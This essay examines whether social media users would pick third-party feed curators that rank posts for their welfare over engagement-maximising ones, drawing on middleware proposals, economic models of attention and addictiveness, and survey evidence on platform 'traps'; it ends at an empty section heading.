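# Would users choose feed curators that serve their welfare over curators that maximise engagement?

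## What a feed curator is and what choosing one involves

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a person sees when they open a service such as Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Far more posts exist than anyone could read, so a curator, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, picks a few dozen and puts them in order. On the big platforms, the curator is the company's own ranking program, which mostly favours posts predicted to draw engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent looking. For some years, some scholars and technologists have argued for opening the job to outsiders, so that many curators could compete for the users of one network. Some of these curators might rank posts for the user's welfare instead of for engagement, but people disagree about whether users would want them.

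Early social networks put the newest post first. Companies turned to ranking once the volume of posts grew and they wanted to show people things from outside their own circle, as Singh recounts in *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* (2025).

### How a feed is made

A feed curator gathers candidate posts, scores them, and then adjusts their order. X is a convenient example because it published the code for its main feed, For You, on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). The account below follows X's (2026) description of its May update.

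Candidates come from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search across the whole network. In the search, a model turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, turns every post into a similar list, and fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from an account the user has blocked or muted.

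Next comes the score. A neural network of the type that underlies chatbots estimates how likely this particular user is to take each of fifteen actions on a post. Most of them are friendly or neutral, such as liking, replying, sharing or lingering. The rest are marking the post "not interested", muting or blocking its author, and reporting it. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

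score = sum of (weight × probability of the action)

Likes and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. X's description gives the formula but not the values, so this example uses made-up weights: 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a report. Suppose the curator has two posts to rank, a friend's holiday photograph and a clip in which a politician from the user's own side humiliates an opponent.

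| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0 = 0.30 |
| Political clip | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.08 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.48 |

The clip ranks first because, although the user is less likely to like it than the photograph, they are five times as likely to reply to it, and replies have a weight of 10. If that weight were 2, the photograph would rank first, with a score of 0.22 to the clip's 0.08, even though the model's predictions about the user would be the same. A good part of what people call "the algorithm" is therefore a short list of weights that somebody at the company chose.

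The actual weights can be very uneven. Researchers at New York University's CSMaP drew attention to a file in the code that Twitter released in 2023, which apparently counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as 75. Platforms change their weights often, as an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute noted at the time, and Twitter had already changed that file once since publishing it.

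The last step adjusts the order. X's model scores each post without regard to the others in the batch, so the program adds variety afterwards by lowering the scores of further posts by an author who already appears. If that rule halved the clip's score to 0.24, the photograph would move above it. The program also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, selects the highest-scoring posts, and runs a final check for deleted posts, spam and violence. A separate module places the advertisements.

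Even this sort of curator takes some account of what people dislike, but only when they act on it, and it counts a furious reply the same as a grateful one. Users cannot change that. Singh divides what shapes a feed into the goal it pursues, the data it draws on and the weight each item gets, and finds that much of each is unknown to users and outside their control. Facebook uses the same ranking program, with the same goal, to choose different posts for different people.

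### Handing the ranking to someone else

Middleware is third-party software, chosen by the user, that sits between a platform and its users and takes over ranking or moderation. A Stanford University group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the idea widely known. The group convened in January 2020 to study the power of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple, and published its proposal that November in the Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to which Fukuyama contributed, quotes the original definition, in which middleware would add "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers".

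The group did not specify how much that layer should do. In an interview with ProMarket (2020), Fukuyama described a range of options. At the light end, an outside service only labels posts, for example to note that a claim is disputed. At the heavy end, the platform becomes a "dumb pipe" and the middleware company supplies both the ranking and the user interface. He had no preferred version, but expected platforms to fight the heavy one because it would undermine their business model. He also doubted that a market would form by itself. He thought people would probably pay something for the service, but too little to sustain many companies, so the law would have to make platforms open their data to outside software and share advertising revenue.

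Fukuyama worried mainly about political power. He thought a company that can sway what a very large number of citizens see is dangerous whoever runs it, and he wanted that control divided among many parties. He readily conceded that QAnon believers would get a QAnon filter. When critics objected that middleware would not reduce toxic content and might worsen it, Fukuyama replied in *The Future of Platform Power* that neither governments nor companies may legitimately suppress such content, and that the proposal rests on a view about freedom of speech. That defence would hold even if most users picked feeds that were bad for them, so it leaves open which feeds they would pick.

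An early version of the idea came from the Internet Content Rating Association, which planned in the early 2000s to let people filter the web through curators they trusted. A parent could use a church's block-list, for example, or an adult could block most sexual content but allow health pages recommended by Planned Parenthood. Keller (2021) reports in *The Future of Platform Power* that no curators came forward, because the work was hard and the scheme gave them no way to earn money. In 2019 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Protocols, Not Platforms*, an essay in which the technology writer Mike Masnick proposed that social networks run on open standards, as email does, with competing filters and interfaces built on them. Masnick (2019) reported that Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cited the essay that December when he announced the project that became Bluesky, a network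 where users can now subscribe to feeds that other people build.

The closest forerunner to a market in curators is a plan that the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram presented to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2019. *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet* (2019) describes two designs. "Final ranking providers" would receive the platform's processed data about posts and users and return a ranking. "Constraint providers" would leave the platform's ranking in place but impose conditions on it, such as equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning items on average. In both designs, the platform would keep control of the content, display and advertising, and would pay the provider a commission.

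So an outside curator might control only the second of the three steps, or all three and the interface too. In any version, it can rank only what people have posted. It can hide a cruel post from its target, but Hogg and colleagues observe that this does little for the target if everyone else still sees it. To protect privacy, Fukuyama proposed that middleware should not have access to what a user's friends share privately. Keller estimated, while warning that good data are scarce, that on Facebook this could deprive a curator of the content of over 80 percent of users. Facebook's own program would still have access to everything, so a rival could lose users because it had less material to rank, whatever it ranked for.

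A curator also depends on the platform's terms of access. Zuckerman and Brickman (2025), in *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, describe some existing middleware, including Gobo, their own laboratory's tool for combining and filtering feeds, and Tournesol, a browser extension that recommends YouTube videos based on volunteers' comparisons. They also describe Block Party, which let people harassed on Twitter block abusers in bulk. Block Party stopped offering this after Elon Musk bought Twitter and sharply raised the price of data access.

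### What could count as serving the user

A welfare-serving curator ranks items by some stated standard of what is good for the user. It could use at least four standards, and the political clip would rank differently under each.

Stated preferences are what a person says she wants when asked. If the user has told the app that she likes politics and comedy, a curator that goes by her settings will rank the clip, which is both, near the top.

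Her reflective preferences are what she would endorse wanting after informed thought. If she learned that the clip stops just before the opponent's answer, and that she spends forty minutes a night on others like it, she might well decide she would rather have seen something else. By this standard, the clip belongs near the bottom of her feed. Nobody can observe a reflective preference directly. Asking her the next morning whether the clip was worth her time gets closer than a settings page does, but her reply is still a stated preference, just one she has thought about a little more.

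Measured wellbeing concerns how she fares rather than what she wants. A researcher might ask about her mood that evening, or her satisfaction with life over a month. The clip made her laugh, so it scores slightly above zero on mood and probably zero on life satisfaction. A report about a war could lower her mood even though she is glad to have read it. Wellbeing is also hard to use in practice, because a curator has to score posts one at a time, while wellbeing over a month reflects the whole feed and the rest of her life.

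The fourth standard is the effect on society. One much-discussed effect is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. If clips like this one widen that gap, the clip scores below zero on this standard, and most of the harm falls on people other than the viewer. The benefits of avoiding that harm are spread just as widely, so a user who gives up such clips loses some amusement and barely changes the country's politics. She could sincerely want everyone to have a calmer feed and still not choose one for herself. Bridging, which ranks up content that people on opposing sides both value, is designed mainly to meet this fourth standard, so whether individual users would choose it needs separate evidence.

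Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that it also serves users. They can point to revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests she wants, and say that behaviour is better evidence than surveys, in which people may describe who they would like to be. On that view, the clip's 0.48 is already a welfare score, or close to one. But a reply is weak evidence that a person wanted the clip, since people also reply to things that annoy them.

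In principle, none of the four standards needs new machinery. A curator can use a different prediction in the scoring step, such as the probability that the user would call a post worth her time, and can mix it with the probability of a reply in any proportion. Platforms have moved in this direction themselves. Singh notes that YouTube added "user satisfaction" to its goals in 2015 and that Facebook added "meaningful social interactions" in 2017, though Facebook's change seems to have backfired.

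### Acts that pass for choice

"Users chose it" can describe several different acts. The most deliberate is picking a curator once, from a menu or by installing something. This takes a minute, usually when no tempting post is on the screen, and it may work as a commitment device, a way for a person to limit her own later choices. Wolfram relies on this kind of choice when he responds to the worry that people would see only views like their own. He answers that they would at least know they had chosen to, as they know which television channel they are watching.

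That answer does not cover people who never open the menu. Users who stay with the default, the feed they get without choosing anything, may be content, unaware of the alternatives or uninterested, and an observer can't tell which. The designers of these schemes expected many users to do this. In *Protocols, Not Platforms*, Masnick assumed that most people would not want to manage their own settings and would rely on third parties, and he listed complexity among the problems that could make the plan fail.

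Returning every day is stronger evidence that people get something out of a service, and companies closely track retention, which is whether users keep coming back over weeks or months. But people come back for the network as well as the feed. Zuckerman and Brickman point out that a Facebook user can leave, but cannot have the same experience elsewhere unless all her friends leave too. Her return shows that she prefers the network and feed together to having neither, but not that she prefers this curator to another one on the same network.

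Users also react to single posts. Each reaction takes a second or two, and platforms record enormous numbers of them. The scoring step learns mainly from these reactions. One person can do all four things in ways that conflict. For example, she might subscribe to a quiet feed on Sunday, find on Monday that the app has opened on its default, come back on Tuesday because her sister posts there, and reply angrily to a clip. An engagement-maximising curator would treat the angry reply as the best evidence of what she wants, though a survey on Sunday evening would have given nearly the opposite result.

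An experiment that assigns people to a feed can show that the feed improves their mood, but not that any of them would have chosen it. Low use of an alternative may reflect what was available rather than what people wanted. The Internet Content Rating Association's users, for example, had no outside curators to choose from. The question of what users would choose is therefore too vague to test. Evidence can help answer more specific questions about which curators people would adopt when given the option, which they would keep using weeks later, and which they would endorse on reflection, as well as how many people would do each and under which defaults.

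## The case that an open market would reproduce engagement optimisation

People who expect an open market in curators to produce feeds much like today's disagree about whether that would be a bad outcome. Some think current feeds hold people's attention because people like them, so a rival would have to offer more of the same. Others think people would choose curators that hold their attention and later regret it.

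### What people do and what they say

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, belongs to the first group. He bases his argument on the launch of Facebook's News Feed in 2006. Users hated it. Some protested outside the company's offices in Palo Alto, and far more joined online protests, most of them organised on Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg apologised and promised better controls over what people shared, but he kept the feed. Thompson says the next fifteen years proved the company right. Krycho's *Revealed and Stated Preferences* quotes his more general claim, from 2021, that revealed preference is "a far more powerful indicator" than stated preference.

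Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook distinguished between users' behavioural and aspirational selves. Many people told the company in surveys that they preferred news stories to frivolous posts, but then clicked almost exclusively on baby photos and funny videos.

Executives at Meta, which owns Instagram, have made similar arguments in public. When Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian complained in 2022 that Instagram was filling up with video, its head, Adam Mosseri, replied that users were already sharing and watching more of it, and that the shift would continue "even if we change nothing" (Fortune, 2022). He went further in September 2026, after Australia announced a bill that would make platforms let users opt out of recommended content (Reynoso, 2026, *Australia targets big tech with algorithm opt-out bill*). He said that when people switch off Instagram's ranking, engagement can fall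 by as much as half and their satisfaction scores drop steeply too (The Next Web, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

In *You and the Algorithm*, Nick Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, objected to critics who portray people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". According to City AM's *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed*, he wanted people to consider their own responsibility before blaming machines. He also wanted them to have more control, and Facebook was then introducing a way to switch to a chronological feed.

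The same argument applies to middleware, though none of these men was discussing it. If engagement measures what people want, then a curator that ranks for something else gives them less of what they want, and they will leave it however good its description sounds. Their choices from a menu of curators might even be a poor guide to what they want. Thompson quotes Sam Lessin, a former Facebook executive, on a man who complained that Facebook had recommended him a very crass video. Lessin thought the man would probably love the video, but that clicking on it would make him feel like the kind of person who clicks on such things. TikTok users don't have to make that choice, because the next video plays automatically. Choosing a curator is a deliberate choice like that click, so on Lessin's account people would subscribe to a feed of thoughtful long reads but spend their time elsewhere.

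Many users wouldn't subscribe to a curator at all. In a 2010 talk on how to use Twitter, Thompson told his business school audience that with some effort they could see exactly what they needed. Most of them didn't make the effort, and he now treats it as an axiom that convenience matters most.

Critics often respond with food analogies. In Birchtree's *Revealed preference for donuts*, a child picks a donut over a strawberry most of the time, and the question is whether a parent should therefore never serve fruit again. Krycho calls it dangerous nonsense to treat revealed preferences as a standard of what people ought to get. Both are objecting to the moral conclusion that people should get what they choose, if Thompson draws it. The donut example somewhat supports his forecast of what people would choose, since the child usually picks the donut.

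The forecast has other weaknesses. People who stayed on Facebook after 2006 may have stayed for their friends rather than for the feed. Mosseri's figure compares Instagram's ranking with plain chronological order, which he says fills up with posts from brands and publishers. A curator that ranked for some other goal could avoid that. The Next Web points out that he gave no figures for regret or for how people felt afterwards. Still, he reported a fall in satisfaction, which is some evidence against the view that engagement and satisfaction generally diverge.

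The pessimists have to show that people choose badly by their own standards, which requires deciding which of their wishes count. In *Against the New Paternalism*, Whitman complains that economic theories of self-control "take sides" when they favour some of a person's interests over others, and that they ignore the private bargains people strike with themselves. A woman who watches clips until midnight and regrets it at breakfast might be wrong to regret it. That's a fair point, but it doesn't favour Thompson, because subscribing to a quieter feed is one of those private bargains, and Whitman gives no reason to put her midnight clicks ahead of it.

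### A user in two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how people can choose against their own wishes. They start with a party guest who has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl because she ate the chips, though she may not want more. The company in their model is in a similar position to the host. It wants only to make its users happy, not to earn advertising money, but it can observe only how long they stay.

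The authors split the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the post on the screen, and a far-sighted self, whose judgement they treat as what the user really wants. Posts arrive one at a time, and four numbers describe what happens:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the far-sighted self, as long as she still wants to be there.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
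- *q*, the span, is the chance after each post that she wants another. Once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her.
- *p*, which the authors call moreishness, is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one.

A visit has two phases. While she is interested she gains *v* − *W* per post, and her interest lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. After that she would like to leave, but she can do so only when a post fails to hook the impulsive self. She therefore stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average and loses *W* on each. Adding the phases together gives

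net value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The far-sighted self also decides whether to open the app. She doesn't need to know the four numbers, only roughly what a visit will be worth to her, and she stays away if that is negative.

Suppose that *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, and that the company tries out more and more moreish posts.

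| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The company sees visits get longer until the user suddenly quits, just when she seems most enthusiastic. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the user gets zero net value at the setting with the longest visits, which in this example are 30 posts long.

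Longer visits can also leave users better off. If moreishness stays at 0 and the span rises from 0.9 to 0.95, a visit lengthens from 10 posts to 20 and its net value doubles from 20 to 40. The company can't distinguish the two cases by visit length alone. Moreish posts may also be better posts. If *v* climbs from 3 towards 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the net value of a visit rises to a peak of about 25 when *p* is 0.68, then falls to zero when *p* is about 0.97, where visits are longest. A company that chased engagement would therefore benefit its users until *p* reached 0.68.

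More generally, in the model, if the posts with the longest visits are not the best ones for the user, they must be more moreish, or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per post, or both. A long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video is an example of the second case. If no posts are very moreish and all are worth about the same, ranking by engagement leaves her only slightly worse off. Thompson could accept the whole model and reply that social media mostly meets those two conditions.

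The paper briefly considers a third-party browser plugin that re-ranks a platform's posts based on what the user does. It concludes that, without other information, the plugin would also have to rely on engagement. So in an open market, a curator with no interest in holding anyone's attention could still end up optimising for engagement as the platforms do, because clicks and time spent are the data it has.

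But the same model gives a reason for optimism that the paper doesn't develop. The model has only one company, which can take almost everything from the user before she leaves. If she could choose between a curator worth 1 to her and another worth 20, and her far-sighted self made the choice, she would take the second. With that choice available, the model predicts engagement-maximising curators only if nobody can tell which posts are good for her, or if her impulsive self picks the curator.

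It also suggests that how often people open an app is better evidence than how long they stay, because the far-sighted self decides when to open it. Ranking does fairly well on that measure. A 2014 internal Facebook report, quoted by Birchtree, found that people who could turn ranking off eventually logged in less often, though the alternative was again no ranking at all.

The model leaves out habits, which might make *p* grow with use, and it treats posts as independent draws from an unchanging supply. It also assumes that the far-sighted self is right, an assumption Whitman criticises.

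### An hour on one feed or half an hour on another

Suppose a user's time is worth 2 units of value a minute elsewhere. Feed A gives her 1.5 units a minute and holds her for 60 minutes, so she gets 90 units and gives up 120, for a net value of −30. Feed B gives her 2.5 units a minute and holds her for 30 minutes, so she gets 75 and gives up 60, for a net value of +15. An engagement-maximising curator would still prefer A because it gets twice the minutes.

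If she foresees all this, she picks B, even if she is ordinarily impatient. Suppose she enjoys the feed now but later loses sleep or has unfinished work because of the time she spent on it, and she gives those later losses only 82 percent of their full weight. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) cites that figure, an estimate of people's bias towards the present from an experiment by Annastasia Fedyk. She would still pick B unless she gave later losses less than 25 percent of their full weight.

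For the remaining rows of the table, suppose also that A puts its best posts at the top, so that the first ten minutes are worth 4 units each and the other fifty are worth 1 each. The total is still 90.

| How she chooses | How A looks | How B looks | She picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| She foresees the whole visit and its cost | 90 − 120 = −30 | 75 − 60 = +15 | B |
| She counts later costs at 82 percent | 90 − 98.4 = −8.4 | 75 − 49.2 = +25.8 | B |
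| She counts only what the feed gives her | 90 | 75 | A |
| She expects to leave A after ten minutes | 40 − 20 = +20 | 75 − 60 = +15 | A |
| She goes by the first minute of each | 4 | 2.5 | A |

Pessimists think the typical user is like the woman who expects to leave A after ten minutes. She is right that A's posts are better at the start, but she underestimates how long she will stay, and this leaves her 45 units worse off than she would have been with B.

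She may be right to count only what the feed gives her. If she is stuck in a waiting room and her time is worth less than 0.5 units a minute elsewhere, A is the better feed for her. Defenders of revealed preference have this case in mind. In both this case and the pessimists' case, the company records the same sixty minutes on A and a return the next day.

How the app offers the choice also matters. She is more likely to think about whole evenings if she sets her curator once than if she chooses every time she opens the app, with A's best posts already on the screen. She might also learn from a week of lost evenings to stop trusting her plan to leave after ten minutes, and choose based on how those evenings went.

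### More rivals can mean more addictive feeds

Competition should hurt a curator like A, and sometimes it would. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) identifies when it wouldn't, without assuming that users fool themselves.

In the model, each platform chooses a level of "addictiveness". Raising it makes the service worse for any given amount of time users spend there, but makes each extra minute more tempting. Users see the levels, join as many platforms as they like, and then divide a limited amount of attention among them. Platforms charge users nothing and earn more when they get more attention.

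Competition then has two opposing effects on addictiveness. A user with alternatives can refuse a bad service, which reduces addictiveness. But once she has joined several, each can take time from the others by becoming slightly more addictive. The outcome depends on how scarce her attention is. If she would spend all her available attention on a monopolist's service anyway, the monopolist has no reason to make it addictive. Two rivals would still compete for shares of that attention, and with two or more platforms the equilibrium always includes some addictiveness.

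With the functions Ichihashi and Kim use for illustration, a user with 0.5 units of attention gets a net benefit of about 0.14 under a monopolist and 0.11 under two rivals, even though the rivals offer her more variety. With 0.9 units, she gets about 0.05 under the monopolist, who can now go after her spare attention, and 0.08 under the rivals.

Adding platforms makes attention scarcer relative to what is on offer. Under a technical condition on the value of the first moments spent on a service, the paper proves that for any fixed amount of attention there is some number of platforms beyond which users would do better if the platforms colluded. This is a problem for supporters of middleware, who want many curators. In the model, one user's limit on her own time doesn't change what the platforms offer, so nobody sets one, even though everyone could gain if they all did.

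However, the result depends on users dividing their time among platforms. Ichihashi and Kim note that a user who could join only one of several rivals would join one that isn't addictive at all. The outcome in a market for curators therefore depends heavily on how the market is set up. A middleware company that takes over the whole feed is close to the one-platform case, because choosing it rules out the others. An app that offers a dozen feeds as tabs is closer to the case where rivals compete for users' time.

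The model also fits feeds less well than it fits whole platforms. It treats joining as a serious decision made by someone who knows what will follow. In the paper's examples, joining can lead to a habit that is hard to shake or require handing over personal data. By contrast, a user commits to very little by trying a new feed for a minute, and she can leave with a tap. According to the paper, the model doesn't suit people who can join an addictive service and use it cautiously. It includes only a single typical user and no network effects.

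### Why few firms sell self-restraint

People who know that A holds them for too long should want a curator that makes them stop, and somebody should be making money by selling one. Laibson, an economist at Harvard, looked for such products in a 2018 lecture. He counted only commitment devices that have no other use and were not designed by behavioural economists. His short list included web-blocking software such as the Freedom app and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand, along with people's habit of deleting apps to stop themselves using them. In experiments, many people accept limits on their own choices but are rarely willing to pay for them.

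Laibson attributes much of this to naivety. In his simplest example, a task takes effort one day and brings a benefit the next. A person who values later benefits at 80 percent of immediate ones plans to put in 1 unit of effort tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes she puts in only 0.8. If she foresees this, she'll accept a device that holds her to the plan, provided it's cheap enough. A naive person expects to keep to the plan anyway, so she sees the device only as a loss of freedom.

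Fedyk's participants judged other people's bias fairly accurately but saw none in themselves. On a scale where 1 means no bias, they estimated 0.87 for others, against a true figure of 0.82, and 1.03 for themselves. People like this might recommend a welfare-serving curator to others but never install one themselves.

So far this supports the pessimists, but what Laibson calls the commitment puzzle also includes employers and universities that impose deadlines, progress reports and attendance rules, and thrive without advertising them. No university advertises that it blocks the wifi in its classrooms, for example. Laibson argues that people choose an employer by its reputation, by what current employees say, and by their own memories if they already work there, rather than by predicting how they will behave under its rules. A firm whose deadlines make its staff productive and well paid gets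 good reports, and it attracts people who would have objected to the deadlines if asked.

A welfare-serving curator could succeed in the same way. It would gain users because people told their friends that they sleep better, not because it was marketed on its limits.

But Laibson's explanation also requires that people can't switch immediately. An employee can't change jobs in the ten minutes before a deadline, but someone whose feed ends at ten o'clock can open another a minute later. Laibson thinks this kind of private restraint works badly at home, where there is usually nobody to enforce it. He also expects that too little information about other people's experience will reach the market. Many gyms, for example, record every visit with swipe cards but generally don't publish how often the average member turns up. An open market in curators would have the same gap if it showed how many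 people had subscribed to a feed but not how they felt about it a month later.

### How curators earn their money

A curator funded by advertising has a direct incentive to increase the time users spend on its feed. If advertisers pay by the minute, a curator whose visits last twice as long as a rival's earns twice as much from each one, and it can spend the difference on promotion or on becoming an app's default. If platforms shared their advertising revenue with middleware companies, as Fukuyama suggests, those companies would have the same incentive.

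The strength of the incentive depends on how far ahead the curator looks and whether its users learn. Someone who opens B every evening for thirty days gives it 900 minutes. If she opened A instead, A would get 1,800 minutes, but only 600 if she got fed up and quit after ten evenings. An advertising-funded curator with patient owners and users who learn might therefore prefer to be B, though one that needs revenue this quarter probably wouldn't.

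Under a flat subscription, platforms earn nothing extra when users spend more time on them. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms funded by flat fees choose zero addictiveness. Users aren't necessarily better off, though, because the fee can exceed what the improvement is worth to them. Ichihashi and Kim prove that users do better under advertising when the total amount of attention is fixed and there are at least two platforms. With the same illustrative utility function, one unit of attention and two platforms, a user's net benefit is about 0.56 under advertising. Under subscription, the feeds are worth 0.79 to her, but she pays 0.31 in fees, leaving 0.48. This calculation covers only the user's own welfare and leaves out any effect of addictive feeds on other people.

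A subscription also doesn't help much if users misjudge themselves. The woman who plans to leave A after ten minutes values a visit to A at 20 units and a visit to B at 15, so before she has tried either she would pay more for A. Users can also make the opposite mistake and pay for a curator they rarely use. Laibson lists health clubs among the businesses in which researchers have found contracts that exploit naive customers. A curator with a worthy description could similarly profit from people who pay every month but keep scrolling elsewhere. Its subscriber count would reflect what they wished they wanted more than what they read.

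Curators run by volunteers or charities wouldn't need users' time or fees, though somebody would have to cover their costs. They would still face the difficulty Kleinberg and colleagues raised about the browser plugin. To rank posts for a user's good, they need evidence of what is good for her, and her behaviour is by far the easiest evidence to collect.

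## The case for opening the market: better choices and less concentrated power

Supporters of an open market in curators usually give two reasons, often together. They predict that people who can choose who ranks their posts will get feeds that suit them better. They also object to one company deciding what a billion people see, and want to split up that power whether or not anyone's feed improves. Users' choices could prove the prediction wrong, but they mostly don't affect the objection to concentrated power.

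### Choosing before the posts appear

The argument that users would make better choices starts with when they choose. Suppose a clip gives a user 10 units of pleasure tonight but lost sleep takes away 11 tomorrow, and she values later gains and losses at 82 percent of immediate ones, the figure Laibson cites. When the clip is on her screen, she compares 10 with about 9 (0.82 × 11) and watches it. If she decides on Sunday what Monday's feed will contain, both the pleasure and the loss are in the future, so she compares 8.2 with 9 and leaves the clip out, even though her tastes and impatience are the same.

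She also has more time to read a review or ask a friend, because she might pick a curator twice a year, while an evening of scrolling involves hundreds of decisions about posts. She can also hand over decisions she isn't equipped to make. Hogg and colleagues describe middleware providers as "delegated user agents", and a user can trust a particular hospital to check a health claim without knowing herself whether it is true.

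Platforms give users few ways to express a considered choice. On a panel that Hendrix (2021) transcribed in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*, Fukuyama complained that users can't tell platforms what they would rather not see. The "not interested" button lets users do this, but only for one post at a time, while they are looking at it.

Choosing a curator in a calm moment keeps people from choosing impatiently, but not from choosing out of vanity. Lessin worried that people choose things that fit their picture of themselves, and they can do that just as easily when calm. The choice also has to last, and it won't if a more tempting feed is always one tap away. So this argument is strongest when switching is easy enough for people to try several curators, but too much trouble to do on impulse late at night.

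### What staying on a platform shows

A platform offers its feed and its network as a bundle. Suppose a user's friends on the network are worth 50 units a month to her, and the feed is worth −10 because it annoys her more than it amuses her. The bundle is worth 40, so she stays, and to the company she looks like a loyal customer. The company could let the feed's value to her fall to −49 and she would still have no reason to leave. If she could keep the network and change the feed, she would switch to any curator worth more than −10 to her.

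Keller compares middleware to the unbundling rules in telecommunications, which made established companies license resources that newcomers couldn't easily duplicate. On social media, those resources are users' data and posts. With access to these, a rival curator could compete on ranking quality without first persuading users' friends to move.

The best evidence that people stay on platforms they would rather be without comes from Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They recruited American college students in the summer of 2023 and asked users of TikTok or Instagram to put a price on giving up the platform for four weeks. The students answered under three conditions:

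| Who deactivates | Average payment TikTok users wanted | Average payment Instagram users wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | $55 | $47 |
| The student, after researchers have asked all other participants at the university to do the same for pay | $39 | $37 |
| Every participant at the university, including the student | −$24 | −$6 |

The minus signs in the last row mean that the average user would have paid to have everyone's account switched off, including her own. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid for this. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because a computer would draw an offer at random and a student whose price was below it would receive the full offer. Overstating her price could only lose her a deal she wanted.

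Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. A person in one would rather use the product than be the only one without it, but would like it best if nobody had it. The TikTok averages give a rough idea of its size. If a month in which nobody on campus has TikTok counts as zero, a month of using it along with everyone else is worth −$24. Being the only one without it must be $55 worse, or about −$79. She keeps the app because −$24 is better than −$79, and she need not be impatient or mistaken to do so.

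These figures need some caution. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. The mass deactivation depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students. That never happened, though the students asked about it put the chance at 45 percent on average. The answers also changed with the wording. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said yes when asked hypothetically whether they would prefer a world without the platform. The median Instagram user placed a small positive value of $10 on the platform's existence. But when the researchers ran the same procedure with map apps, users wanted the apps to exist, so the method doesn't automatically produce negative values.

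The study shows that at least some heavy users stay for reasons other than liking what they get. That weakens Thompson's reading of the News Feed's history, which treats fifteen years of continued use as proof that users liked it. But the students could only keep a platform or lose it, not choose another feed, so their answers don't show which curator they would have picked.

### How much of the trap a new curator could remove

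People stay in the trap because avoiding the feed means leaving the network. A user with her own curator could keep her account, see her friends' photographs and hear about Saturday's party without accepting the platform's ranking, so the fear of missing out would no longer be a reason to accept that ranking.

This would probably help more on Instagram than on TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who preferred a world without their platform why they still used it. On Instagram, 76 percent mentioned the fear of missing out, compared with 40 percent on TikTok. A quiet curator can still show a student her friends' news, but if she is afraid of being the only one at lunch who hasn't seen a video, she needs the feed that everyone else watches. A third of the TikTok group also mentioned addiction, and a less addictive feed might help them directly.

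Other people's use of the platform also makes it worse for her. The average student in the study valued TikTok at $39 if few others on campus had it, and at −$24 if everyone else did. Bursztyn and colleagues aren't sure why. People may enjoy being among the few with access, or they may like the information on the platform more than the socialising. Either way, switching curator wouldn't stop her classmates from posting and comparing themselves with each other.

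Posts would also change slowly, because authors write for the feed that most of their readers use. Suppose an author can write an angry or a calm version of the same post. The platform's feed shows the angry version to 30 percent of her followers who use it and the calm one to 10 percent. A quieter curator shows the angry version to 5 percent of its users and the calm one to 20 percent. If a tenth of her followers use the quieter curator, the angry version reaches 27.5 percent of all her followers and the calm one 11 percent, so she writes the angry one. The calm version reaches more people only after about 57 percent of her followers have switched. Until then, users of the quieter curator get a better selection of posts, but those posts are still written for the platform's feed.

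Each person who switches gets almost none of that benefit, so too few may switch. An agreement to switch together might not hold either. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that coordination alone would end the trap they found, because people might still want the platform when few others use it. Similarly, on a campus where most people have quiet feeds, someone might enjoy being the one who has seen the gossip.

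Platforms could also put people who switch curators at a disadvantage. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a summary for policymakers, points out that a company can raise demand for its product by making it worse to go without it. Their original paper mentions the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone. A platform that had to admit outside curators could do something similar, for example by showing some posts late to people who use those curators.

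### Needs that one feed ignores

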